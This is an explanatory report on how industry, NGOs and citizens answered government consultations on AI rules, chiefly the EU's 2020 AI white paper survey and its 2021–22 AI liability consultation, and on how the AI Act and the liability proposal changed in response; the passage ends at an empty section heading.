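# What public consultation responses reveal about which AI safety duties industry resists

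## How consultations work and which duties are at issue

In a public consultation, a government asks people outside it for comments before it settles a policy. Companies, trade bodies (associations that speak for member companies), charities, universities and private citizens reply in writing, and the government usually publishes the replies. From 2020 to 2026, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each held consultations on rules for artificial intelligence. They asked how developers should test their models, whether outsiders should get to examine them, what firms should report when something goes wrong, and who should pay when an AI system harms someone.

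A written reply to a consultation is usually called a submission. It ties a named organisation to a view on a known date, often about draft wording that anyone can look up, so it is one of the better records of which duties companies resist. It is also advocacy, and how much one can read into it depends on what the government asked and what it was then required to do with the answers. Research for the UK government's *Better consultations better evidence* showed that respondents often treat a consultation as something like a petition, where who speaks matters more than what they say, while civil servants use the answers as evidence for a decision.

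### What governments must do with the answers

The lightest procedure is the open questionnaire, which often accompanies a white paper, a document that describes a government's plans before it drafts a law. In the EU, the duty to consult comes from Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, set out the details in its 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines. An initiative that comes with an impact assessment (a study of the options and their effects) normally needs an online consultation of at least 12 weeks. The Commission publishes the contributions and should tell respondents how it used them and, under section 5.3.1, why it did not take up certain suggestions. It gives this explanation in one summary for everybody, so a company that objects to a particular clause cannot count on a reply about it. A commentary on Euronews (2026) cited the requirement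 to explain and asked the Commission to email the summary to every participant.

The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) loosened these rules in April 2026. The Commission said that respondents had complained of long, overlapping and repetitive consultations, and it now aims to consult the public only once on each initiative. It may shorten the 12-week period by up to six weeks when it runs other consultations on the same initiative. In cases of extreme urgency, a single Commissioner may waive the usual standards, though the Commission promised to document every waiver. The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno argued in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the reform risks turning treaty obligations into choices at the Commission's discretion. In *By invitation only*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International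 EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) objected that the Commission set no transparency, balance or registration requirements for its targeted meetings with selected stakeholders. If firms can say more in these meetings, their written submissions show less of what they asked for.

Government principles and court rulings guide public consultations in Britain. Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018), departments should take responses into account, explain how these informed the policy, and publish a reply within 12 weeks or say why they cannot. The principles have no legal force, but the courts have been stricter. *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (Monckton Chambers, 2023) traces four requirements to the 1985 case *Gunning*, which the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. A public body must consult while its proposals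 are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and take the results conscientiously into account.

Not everything called a consultation is one in law, however. In *Eveleigh* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that a government survey of disabled people was not a consultation because it contained no proposal firm enough to comment on, even though the department had called it a consultation and put it on its consultation website. Robertson, Gregory and Edwards (2025), in *The evolving consultation "duty"*, added that one judge left open whether the *Gunning* requirements apply when a public body consults without having to. An open questionnaire about AI may therefore place no obligations on British ministers, while a white paper with definite proposals is more likely to trigger the requirements. The consultation on the UK government's *AI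 regulation* (2023) white paper contained definite proposals, including a statutory duty on regulators. It drew 409 responses, which the government answered more than ten months after publishing the questions.

In the United States, an agency can issue a request for information before it proposes any rule. It publishes questions, collects comments and may then do nothing more. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking also comes before any draft, but it starts the formal rulemaking process. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers comments on 40 federal AI dockets, which are the public files of requests or proposed rules. It includes only dockets that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, so it leaves out cases in which an agency collected comments but never responded.

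That formal process obliges the government to do far more. Under the Administrative Procedure Act an agency that wants to make a binding regulation must generally publish a proposed rule and consider the comments on it. The Act sets no minimum period for commenting, though, as Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes, a presidential order recommends at least 60 days. Agencies must assess and respond to substantive comments, according to the Federal Register's *New submit a formal comment feature* (2014). The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes what follows:

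- The agency may not decide by counting comments for and against. It has to reason from the whole record, which includes data and expert opinion as well as comments.
- If it goes ahead, it must answer the major criticisms in the text that accompanies the final rule, and explain why it did not choose other options.
- It may make small changes, or changes that grow logically out of the proposal, and proceed. For major changes it may publish a supplementary proposal.
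- It may also drop the rule.

An agency with "good cause", such as an emergency, can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. Unlike a request for information, the full procedure lets a reader compare the proposed wording with the final wording and find the agency's stated reasons for the difference.

Successive drafts of a code of practice are harder to rank. A code turns a general legal duty into detailed commitments. The drafters publish a version, collect comments, revise it and publish again. The EU used this method for its code on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI, provides for such codes and for outsiders to take part in writing them, but it does not require the drafters to answer each objection, whereas a US agency must answer major criticisms. Companies can also decline to sign, but signing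 helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, so a changed sentence in a draft can matter a good deal to it. Comparing the drafts also shows when a duty became weaker or stronger, even where nobody gave a reason.

### The duties and who bears them

A proposal to make AI safer usually combines several duties, and a company may accept one and fight another. Its position may also depend on who would have to carry out the duty. Suppose one company (the model developer) trains a language model, a software firm (the system provider) builds a tool on top of it for screening job applications, and a bank (the deployer) uses the tool to choose whom to interview. One company can hold all three roles. Under the AI Act, the screening tool would normally be a high-risk AI system, the Act's term for systems in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, or in regulated products.

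| Duty | What it means, with an example | Who would usually bear it |
|---|---|---|
| In-house evaluation | A firm tests what its own model can do or how it fails. Before release, a developer's staff check whether the model can help a beginner write malicious software. | Model developer; system provider for the finished product |
| External evaluation | People independent of the developer do the testing. A government institute runs its own malicious-software test on the model. | Model developer, who has to let them in |
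| Model access | The developer gives an outside evaluator or regulator something to work with, from ordinary use of the product to the model's internals. The institute receives a version without the safety filters. | Model developer |
| Disclosure to a regulator | A firm gives an authority information that it would otherwise keep. The developer sends in its test results. | Model developer or system provider |
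| Reporting of serious incidents and near misses | A firm tells an authority about actual harm of a listed kind, or about an event that could have caused it. A hospital tool recommends a fatal dose and the patient dies (serious incident), or a nurse notices in time (near miss). | System provider, often with the deployer's help; developer for the most capable models |
| Liability | A firm compensates someone harmed. A delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and its maker pays. Liability is strict when the pedestrian need not prove that anyone was at fault. | Any of the three, or several together |

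Some of these duties look similar in a submission but differ greatly in practice. A developer that discloses its test results still chooses and runs the tests. External evaluation takes away some of that control, but how much depends on the evaluator's access. An institute that can use only the public product may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking it. A firm could therefore sincerely endorse external evaluation but, by objecting to deeper access, leave evaluators able to test very little. The reach of incident reporting similarly depends on how the law defines an incident. If the definition covers only actual harm, no report is required when an AI system recommends an overdose and a nurse notices in time.

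Objections about who bears a duty have some merit. A model developer cannot foresee every use customers will make of its model, and the bank in the example cannot inspect the model's training. The firm in the middle may be unable to grant access to a model it only rents. But each of them also saves money if the duty falls on another. When a developer writes that responsibility should lie with whoever puts the system to use, it may be making a fair point about control, trying to avoid the expense, or both, and the submission alone seldom shows which. In 2023 the British government asked how to allocate legal responsibility for AI throughout the value chain, meaning the line of firms from the model developer to the final user.

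### Coding a position

Five position codes make submissions comparable. A submission takes one code for each duty, never one code for the whole document.

- *Supports as binding*: the respondent accepts that the rules should require the duty. Where the text is a voluntary code, this means binding on those who sign.
- *Supports as voluntary*: the respondent favours the practice but wants each firm to decide.
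- *Asks to narrow*: the respondent accepts a binding duty, but wants it to cover fewer firms, models or events, to demand less, or to fall on someone else.
- *Opposes*: the respondent rejects the duty and offers no voluntary version in its place.
- *Does not address*: the respondent takes no position on the duty.

The codes are coarse. For example, a company that wants a duty to start at a threshold no existing model would reach is still coded as "asks to narrow", even though for now this would have the same effect as no duty. The wording of each request therefore has to appear alongside its code.

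Every case involves comparing the duty in the draft, respondents' positions on it, and the final text, which is the law, code, guidance or policy the government issued afterwards. If the government issued none, that counts as the result. A request for information has no draft, so the comparison starts from the agency's question. If the final text moved toward what companies wanted, the comparison shows that it moved but not why, and researchers disagree about how often comments change rules at all.

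Responses are coded separately for each duty because a respondent can take different positions on different duties, as in this invented example. A draft law would require developers to test advanced models before release and to let independent evaluators test them too. A trade body replies: "We support the requirement for appropriate testing. Whether to involve outside testers should remain a decision for each developer." The trade body *supports as binding* the duty of in-house evaluation, since it endorses the requirement and asks for no change, but it *supports as voluntary* external evaluation. Someone summarizing the reply as a whole could truthfully report either that the industry backs mandatory testing or that it wants to remove half of the testing clause.

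The word "appropriate" may be a courtesy or the start of an argument for less testing. It becomes a request to narrow the duty only if the trade body goes on to say which tests or models it considers inappropriate. The classification also depends on what the body was responding to. If it had written only that it "welcomes appropriate testing" in answer to a request for information that contained no draft duty, nothing would show that it accepts a legal requirement, and the strongest label one could assign would be *supports as voluntary*.

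### Why silence is not consent

The invented trade body wrote nothing about model access, disclosure, incident reporting or liability, so its response is coded *does not address* for those four duties. It may have had reasons for silence other than accepting them. The government may not have asked about them, or the body's members may disagree with one another. A company may also say nothing because it expects that a duty will never apply to it, prefers to raise the matter in a meeting, or leaves the subject to its trade body. Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, trade bodies and coalitions cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, and they suggested that firms and their associations divide the work. If so, a firm's own silence on a legal question such as liability is especially weak evidence of its view.

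The views of organisations that sent nothing are a larger unknown. The European Commission warned in a summary of one of its consultations that the results are not statistically representative, because respondents select themselves. Of the 288 submissions on its better regulation reform, 100 came from business associations and 22 from companies, against 65 from non-governmental organisations. Those figures reflect who had the staff and motive to respond. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, the mix of respondents also varied significantly with how each government had communicated its request. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms about 24%.

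Researchers then make their own selection from the comments. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664, after removing very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files. Individuals wrote about four fifths of the short comments removed. Businesses were the largest group among the remaining comments, with 709. The filter makes sense for a study of cited evidence, but the remaining comments don't measure how many people cared.

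Percentages should therefore be based only on the respondents that took a position on a duty. Suppose 20 companies answer a consultation. Four support binding external evaluation, six want evaluation to be voluntary, and ten do not mention it. Reporting that only six of the 20 object would treat the ten silent companies as supporters. Six of the ten that took a position object to a binding duty, and the views of the other ten are unknown.

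## The EU's 2020 consultation on mandatory requirements for AI

From 19 February to 14 June 2020, the European Commission asked the public what legal requirements it should place on AI. The survey accompanied the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and covered public support for AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. It drew more replies than any later consultation on the AI Act and took place a year before there was a draft law to respond to.

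The white paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission listed six of them: the quality of training data (the examples from which a system learns), the keeping of records and data, information on a system's purpose and nature, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. It asked respondents to score the importance of each from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Because the Commission called the requirements mandatory, the closest code for a high score is *supports as binding*. The match is loose because respondents scored topics without seeing any legal wording. Incident reporting and outside access to models were not among the six, so the scores are not evidence about either.

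### What the scores show

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, used the scores to compare business with everyone else. They started with 1,216 contributions and excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. That left 505: 201 from companies and business associations, 109 from NGOs and consumer organisations, 85 from universities and research institutes, and 110 from others, such as trade unions and public authorities. Foreign companies that gave an EU address stayed in the sample, so Japan's Fujitsu appears under Belgium. Each submission counted once, so a trade body with hundreds of members had the same weight as a single firm.

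The stringency index, which measures how strict a regime each respondent wanted, is the unweighted average of their scores for the six requirements. The predicted mean was 4.18 for business, 4.54 for academics, 4.72 for NGOs and 4.76 for the remaining group. A second index, built the same way from six questions about the dangers of AI, was 3.92 for business and 4.60 for NGOs. Business was less worried than the others and wanted somewhat less regulation, but on average it still scored the requirements above 4.

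Technology companies and their associations made up about a quarter of the business group. They averaged 4.06 on stringency, against 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.4). Tallberg and colleagues concluded that technology firms wanted rules as strict as other firms did. But with only about fifty technology respondents, the sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

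They also found that the gap between business and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, measured by an index of AI start-ups, investment and business activity. For business, predicted stringency fell from about 4.4 at the bottom of the index to about 4.1 at the top. They argue that firms in strong AI countries stand to gain more from an open European market, while NGOs and unions there have already seen more of the harm. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the survey data.

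The statistical evidence that the gap widens is also weaker than the evidence for the basic gap. The regression tables in the preprint *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) imply that the gap grows from roughly 0.2 points at the bottom of the index to 0.8 at the top. The underlying estimate is −0.06 per index point, with a standard error of 0.03, and the table does not mark it as significant at the 5% level. The equivalent estimate for concern about AI is significant at that level. The same tables show that type of organisation explains only about 18% of the variation in stringency, so respondents disagreed far more within the groups than between them.

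The preprint has a separate regression for each requirement as well. Adding its estimates together gives these means:

| Requirement | Business | Academics | NGOs | Business below academics by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 4.05 | 4.60 | 4.80 | 0.55 |
| Quality of training data | 4.12 | 4.58 | 4.73 | 0.46 |
| Keeping of records and data | 4.11 | 4.42 | 4.58 | 0.31 |
| Clear liability and safety rules | 4.36 | 4.67 | 4.84 | 0.31 |
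| Robustness and accuracy | 4.25 | 4.52 | 4.66 | 0.27 |
| Information on purpose and nature | 4.26 | 4.49 | 4.76 | 0.23 |

Business differed most on human oversight, followed by training data, but the margins of error are too wide to say with confidence which it minded more. It gave its highest score to liability, even though trade bodies have fought hard against strict liability. The Commission had asked about "clear" rules, so a company that wants clear rules limiting its liability could honestly answer 5.

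The written comments show more clearly why firms objected to oversight and data rules. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 408 position papers and 6,667 free-text answers for the Commission. Some respondents argued that human oversight would do harm where a system must react faster than a person can, such as to avoid a car crash, and that people sometimes make a system's output less accurate. On training data, respondents wrote that no one can test every scenario or build a completely unbiased dataset, and that collecting enough personal data to detect discrimination may conflict with EU privacy law. They preferred that regulators check a system's results after launch rather than its data beforehand. Renda and colleagues did not attribute these objections to business alone.

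Cost does not seem to explain the pattern. Renda and colleagues estimated what each requirement would cost for a system that took €170,000 to develop. Robustness and accuracy was the most expensive, at €10,733, yet business and academics differed little on it. Training data was the cheapest, at €2,763, and had the second-largest gap between them. The study postdates the consultation, so firms may have had other figures in mind. Oversight and data rules both affect how a company builds its product, whereas most firms would say they were aiming for accuracy anyway.

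### What the high scores hide

Scores this close to the maximum suffer from a ceiling effect, because the scale cannot distinguish between respondents who all chose the top score. The NGOs' mean of 4.80 on human oversight implies that at least about four in five of them gave a 5. Some of those may have wanted far stricter oversight than others, but they could not give a higher score. The real gap between NGOs and business is therefore probably larger than the measured one. Ranking the requirements by the size of the gap is also risky, because NGOs had less room to score above business on some requirements than on others.

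The survey's wording may also have raised scores, because few organisations would tell a government that accuracy is unimportant. The French aerospace company Thales complained in a submission quoted by Tallberg and colleagues that the Commission had emphasised concerns more than opportunities.

A company that did not expect the requirements to apply to it also had little to lose by scoring them highly. Wahl reported in *Commission* (2020) that 42.5% of respondents wanted new compulsory rules only for high-risk applications, while 30.6% were sceptical of that limit. The reach of such rules would depend on what counted as high-risk, and respondents called that definition unclear or in need of improvement in at least 74 of the 408 position papers, more than made any other point. Respondents were more clearly split over the definition of AI itself. Renda and colleagues counted at least 24 business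 respondents who thought it too broad and five who thought it too narrow, while most of the academics and NGOs that criticised its scope wanted it wider. A firm could therefore give human oversight a 5, which would suggest *supports as binding*, and use its attached paper to request a definition that excluded its own products, which would suggest *asks to narrow*.

Outright rejection was also uncommon in the position papers, where only seven of the 408 argued that no new requirements were needed. More than half of the papers did not discuss the requirements. Of those that did, about half broadly agreed with the Commission's approach, about a quarter broadly disagreed, and the rest took some other view. Business associations and large companies were the most likely to take a stance, and they too leaned towards agreement. Most business respondents (74%) did not explicitly mention cost.

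### Who should check

Someone must also verify that a system meets a requirement, and business and its critics disagreed about more than how strict this verification should be. Under EU product law, it is called a conformity assessment and takes place before a product goes on sale. In some cases the provider carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration. In others it must pay a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to inspect and certify products. Assessment by a notified body is a form of external evaluation, and the Commission had suggested in the white paper that these bodies could assess high-risk AI.

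The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published alongside the draft law, summarised the answers. About 62% of respondents supported combining checks before and after a system reaches the market, 28% supported third-party assessment, 21% supported self-assessment in advance, and 3% wanted only checks afterwards. The figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have picked several options. The combination was the first choice of every group, and business respondents' second choice was self-assessment rather than third-party assessment.

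That second choice is more informative than the 62% figure, because the combination did not specify who would do the checking beforehand. An NGO that wanted independent inspectors and a company that wanted to certify itself could both have chosen it.

Respondents were further apart when they answered in their own words. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge stated in its *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* that self-assessment cannot ensure that AI is trustworthy. It asked for an independent testing centre to assess systems in advance, with further checks for software updates and for systems that keep learning in use. PICUM, an NGO that works with undocumented migrants, also wanted "a trusted external actor" to evaluate compliance. Both are coded *supports as binding* for external evaluation. The US Chamber of Commerce, in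 a passage that Renda and colleagues quoted, predicted that a new conformity assessment regime would be "a significant bottleneck" because companies would need regulators' approval before they could launch. It warned that smaller firms would avoid fields labelled high-risk or take their products elsewhere. Based on that passage, the Chamber is coded *opposes* for outside assessment before release.

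OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, instead proposed an international body with a permanent secretariat. The body would continuously measure AI systems, make a kind of "spot check" visit, and share its findings with citizens and elected officials as well as experts. OpenAI thus supported outside scrutiny, but it does not say in the quoted passage whether developers would have to pass an assessment before release or could refuse a spot check.

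Industry was not united either. When asked for further suggestions on assessing compliance, 32 respondents called for independent external assessment. Renda and colleagues noted that these included car makers, as well as NGOs that had coordinated their replies. Car makers already need outside approval for their vehicles, so another external check may have worried them less than it would a software company. But other respondents from heavily regulated industries warned against duplicating the inspections they already faced.

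The case for self-assessment also rested on a shortage of assessors and the cost of certification. Renda and colleagues found that qualified notified bodies were extremely scarce, and that those they consulted could not price the work without clear requirements and test procedures. They estimated that certifying a single system would cost €16,800 to €23,000, or 10 to 14% of its development cost. A company that chose to have its whole quality management system certified and had to build one first would pay €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year, though it could spread this over several products. These sums are small for a large developer but could decide whether a start-up with one product enters the market.

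### From the white paper to the 2024 Act

The Commission considered self-assessment for all high-risk systems and outside assessment for all of them, then chose a mixture. Providers could check most stand-alone systems themselves, because the Commission reasoned that AI was changing quickly and expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop. AI in products that already needed outside certification would stay under the existing procedures. National authorities would inspect systems after release and could order them off the market or impose fines. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) treated conformity assessments and providers' continuing duty to monitor their systems after sale as the proposal's two main means of enforcement.

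The table shows who checks what, and Article 43 of the 2024 Act kept nearly all of this arrangement. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

| High-risk system | April 2021 proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and migration | Provider assesses itself | Provider assesses itself |
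| Biometric systems | For remote identification, self-assessment is possible only if the provider has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications; otherwise a notified body | Same rule, which now also covers biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own safety law, often with a notified body | The same |

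The software firm that sells a tool for screening job applications would therefore certify its own tool under either text, and no outsider would have to review it before a bank starts using it. This is much closer to what business asked for than to what CSER and PICUM wanted. The submissions may not have brought this about, because the shortage of qualified assessors gave the Commission a separate reason to choose self-certification.

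The 2021 proposal let a notified body ask for an AI system's source code where necessary. The Act replaced this with access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numerical values a model acquires in training), which reveals much more about a modern AI system than source code does. But the notified body may ask for this access only after all other reasonable means of verification have proved insufficient.

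Five of the six requirements went into the 2021 proposal, and all five are in the Act, although the EU has since delayed their application. Liability became a separate initiative, after trade bodies such as CCIA Europe had warned that strict liability would chill innovation. Some details of the requirements were softened. The 2021 text required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". In the Act, data need only be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete, which addresses the complaint that perfect datasets do not exist. The record-keeping requirement became duties to write technical documentation and to build systems that log events automatically. The white paper's more contentious idea, that companies should in some cases keep the actual datasets, did not become a separate requirement, though authorities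 can demand access to the data.

The Act kept the requirement for human oversight, which business had scored lowest, with similar adjustments. The proposal required the people overseeing a system to be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, which the Act changed to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The Act also added a duty on deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Parliament and the member states negotiated the text for nearly three years after the proposal, so a change that matches a 2020 submission may owe more to what firms told them later.

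The largest concession was on scope. Under the proposal, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. The Act lets a provider exempt such a system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider may judge for itself both whether the requirements apply to its system and whether the system meets them. To use the exemption, it must document its reasoning and register the system, and it cannot exempt systems that profile people.

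In their 2020 position papers, at least five NGOs asked for fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation studies how a system could affect people's rights. The European Commission rejected the idea in 2021 as unnecessary because users of high-risk systems would normally have to carry out a data protection assessment anyway. The Act nevertheless requires a fundamental rights assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. These organisations carry out the assessment themselves and notify the authorities of the results.

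## The EU's attempt to write liability rules for AI

The Commission left liability out of the AI Act and consulted the public on a separate law in 2021 and 2022. It published a proposal in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Business respondents had given "clear liability and safety rules" their highest score in 2020, but most objected when the Commission asked about rules that would make claims easier to win.

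In most cases, someone who wants compensation has to prove that they suffered damage and that another person's fault caused it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) illustrates with an example why AI makes this hard. A company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city, and one employee supervises them remotely. One robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. It drives into the pushchair and injures the baby.

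The robot's vision system may have misread the scene. Its supplier may not have provided an update, or the cleaning company may not have installed it. The supervisor may have overlooked a warning, or an attacker may have interfered with the sensors. An expert with access to the robot's logs could rule out some of these causes, but the Commission thought that tracing the collision to a specific input would probably remain impossible. The parents would know which robot hit the pushchair but would be unable to show whose mistake caused the collision.

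The Product Liability Directive of 1985 already required producers to pay for certain harm from defective products, even if the producer was not at fault. In the Commission's view, though, the parents could not use the directive against a software supplier, and it gave them no claim against the cleaning company.

### One accident, four remedies

The mildest remedy is disclosure of evidence. The parents suspect that nobody had cleaned the robot's sensors, so they ask the court to order the company to hand over its records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the sensors were dirty. The company can still win by showing that they were clean or that dirt did not cause the collision.

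A presumption of causation helps with the next step. Suppose the records show that the company ran the robot in poor light, against the instructions for use. The parents have proved a fault, but they can't prove that the poor light made the robot miss the pushchair. The court presumes that it did unless the company proves otherwise, for instance by showing that a passer-by pushed the robot. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. It doesn't help the parents if the company followed all its instructions, because they then have no fault to prove.

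Under strict liability, the parents only need to prove that the robot hit the pushchair and injured the baby. The company pays no matter how careful it was. The usual justification is that whoever benefits from exposing the public to a risk should pay for the resulting harm, and many countries already apply strict liability to cars and aircraft. Lawmakers can also make insurance compulsory so that there is money to compensate victims.

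Under a reversed burden of proof, which is slightly milder than strict liability, the company pays unless it proves that it was not at fault. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI and a reversed burden of proof for other operators.

### Who wanted which remedy

The Commission's consultation ran from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission launches consultation*. It covered both the old product liability directive and new rules for AI. It drew 291 responses on the directive, and 233 of those respondents also answered the AI questions. About 40% of the 233 were from business, with 63 business associations and 29 companies. The rest included 95 citizens, 10 NGOs and five national ministries, but only seven consumer organisations.

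The table gives the answers as the European Commission reported them. Business respondents who were neutral or had no opinion make up the rest of each total.

| Remedy | Business | Consumer groups, NGOs and research bodies in favour | EU citizens in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of technical information to the victim | 28 for, 27 against, of 86 | 30 of 32 | 80 of 92 |
| Court infers the missing fact if a company refuses to disclose | 19 for, 54 against, of 86 | 21 of 31 | 77 of 92 |
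| Presumption of causation if the AI provider broke its safety duties | 26 for, 36 against, of 86 | 26 of 32 | 82 of 91 |
| Company must prove how an opaque system worked | 21 for, 54 against, of 86 | 29 of 32 | 81 of 92 |
| Strict liability for some AI, with countries free to go further | 12 for, 59 against, of 84 | 19 of 26 NGOs and research bodies; 4 of 7 consumer groups | 47 of 88 |
| Strict liability for some AI, identical in every country | 28 for, 35 against, of 84 | 18 of 26 NGOs and research bodies; no consumer groups | 68 of 88 |

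Businesses were almost evenly split on disclosure, but twice as many respondents objected when refusing to disclose would have consequences in court. A firm that accepts a duty to disclose but not those consequences could often ignore the duty with little risk.

Business respondents were far more likely to oppose strict liability if it was an EU minimum that countries could exceed than if it was a single uniform rule. A third of them could accept the uniform rule. Consumer groups preferred the minimum. Both sides probably saw that a uniform rule would stop any country from adopting a stricter one.

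Smaller firms were more supportive, with nearly all of the nine small and medium-sized companies that responded approving of harmonised strict liability. The sample is tiny, but their support is plausible because a small firm that buys AI from a large one may well expect to be the victim if the AI causes harm.

The Commission's report contradicts itself on a more basic question, whether people harmed by AI may have less protection than other victims. The Commission wrote in the main text that 54% of business respondents agreed, but in an annex that 54% disagreed. Only the annex figure fits the totals. Of the 139 respondents who agreed, 74 were citizens and 32 were consumer groups, NGOs, ministries or research bodies, leaving at most 33 businesses, whereas 54% of businesses would have been 45. Most business respondents therefore denied the problem the law was meant to solve, even though more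 of them agreed than disagreed that victims could struggle to prove a claim against opaque AI. Some explained in their position papers that national courts could already ease the burden of proof where necessary.

### The arguments on each side

Trade bodies first disputed that a new law was needed. CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, told the consultation that there was no real-world evidence of consumers failing to get compensation for harm from digital products. *Civil liability* (2022), by AmCham EU, the association of American companies in Europe, likewise opposed legislative change on liability for AI. *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023), by BusinessEurope, the confederation of national employers' federations, called the proposed laws a response to "a theoretical concern" and cited the Commission's admission that no relevant court cases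 existed yet.

The Commission explained that the AI systems in question were mostly not yet on the market, and that it wanted rules in place before they arrived. A lack of cases is also hard to interpret, because people who cannot prove a claim have little reason to bring one. The nearest evidence came from the Commission's 2018 evaluation of the product directive, and each side cited the findings that supported its position. BusinessEurope noted that 60 to 70% of cases ended in a settlement and that problems of proof arose mainly with medicines and medical products. BEUC, the umbrella organisation for Europe's consumer groups, cited the finding that failure to prove a defect or its link to the damage accounted for 53% of rejected claims (*Adapting Civil Liability Rules to the New Digital Technologies*, 2022).

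Industry's main argument against strict liability was that it would have a "chilling effect on innovation", as CCIA Europe warned in 2020, according to Tallberg and colleagues. In 2022 CCIA Europe added that strict liability for software updates would discourage companies from maintaining their products. Other business respondents argued that AI was no more dangerous than other technologies. In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, the think tank ECIPE cited a rough Commission estimate that the planned changes to the product directive would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by 25% on average.

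Much of that cost is money that victims would otherwise lose. The Commission argued that it is fairer and more efficient for the cost to fall on whoever caused the harm and could have prevented it. An NGO told the Commission that tougher rules on proof would lead producers to invest more in preventing defects, and that customers would pay more for products they trusted. The German consumer federation, vzbv, called strict liability "urgently needed" in its *Position Paper On AI Liability* (2022). PEOPIL (2024), an organisation of personal injury lawyers, wanted strict liability or, failing that, a reversed burden of proof or presumptions of fault and causation. Its members represent accident victims, so they too have a financial interest in the outcome.

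BEUC concentrated on the burden of proof, which it wanted the professional to carry in any case involving machine learning or automated decisions. It argued that disclosure would not be enough, since few consumers can interpret technical data and companies may claim that the data are trade secrets. Technology companies replied that nobody should have to prove they did nothing wrong. CCIA Europe predicted "frivolous and fraudulent claims".

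BusinessEurope went further and said that even the milder rules the Commission eventually proposed would make companies "guilty until proven innocent". That phrase describes a reversal of the burden of proof much better than a presumption of causation, which helps only claimants who have already established the other elements of their claim. Its more specific objection to disclosure was that claimants would go on "fishing expeditions" through company files, and it asked for safeguards for trade secrets.

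Under the position codes, CCIA Europe *opposes* both strict liability for AI and a reversed burden of proof. BEUC *supports* the reversed burden *as binding*. BusinessEurope *opposes* the presumptions but *asks to narrow* disclosure.

### The proposal of September 2022

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) included disclosure rules and legal presumptions, but not strict liability or a reversed burden of proof. The Commission promised to reconsider strict liability in a later review.

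The Commission openly acknowledged that industry's consultation answers influenced this choice, which governments seldom do. In its impact assessment, it cited the 63% of business respondents who opposed shifting the burden of proof as one reason for ruling out a reversal. It also mentioned strong business opposition when it explained why strict liability should wait. Its other reasons were that several member states had been cautious at a workshop in February 2022 and that the riskiest products did not exist yet. It added that companies' interest in preserving gaps in compensation should not define public policy.

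Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) explains how the proposal would have worked. Under Article 3, a court could order a company to disclose documents about a high-risk system, even before the victim sued, if the victim showed that the claim was plausible. The order could cover only what was necessary and proportionate, and the court had to take trade secrets into account. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation in Article 4 applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove. Frattone thought these thresholds were vague and that the plausibility test might overwhelm claimants.

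The directive also had a large gap, because a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) suggested that it would not cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice. If a bank's recruiter rejected an applicant on a screening tool's recommendation, the applicant might have been unable to use the new rules. Frattone believed courts could have closed this gap where the recommendation had substantially shaped the decision.

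Consumer groups were disappointed. On the day of the proposal, BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022) warned that victims would find the rules "practically impossible" to use. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, said that consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit-scoring system discriminated against them. Business reactions were mixed. Eurochambres, the association of chambers of commerce, welcomed some harmonisation in its *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023) but asked the Commission to avoid disproportionate burdens on developers. Despite its objections, BusinessEurope preferred a fault-based system for AI to the strict liability of the product directive.

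### Software becomes a product

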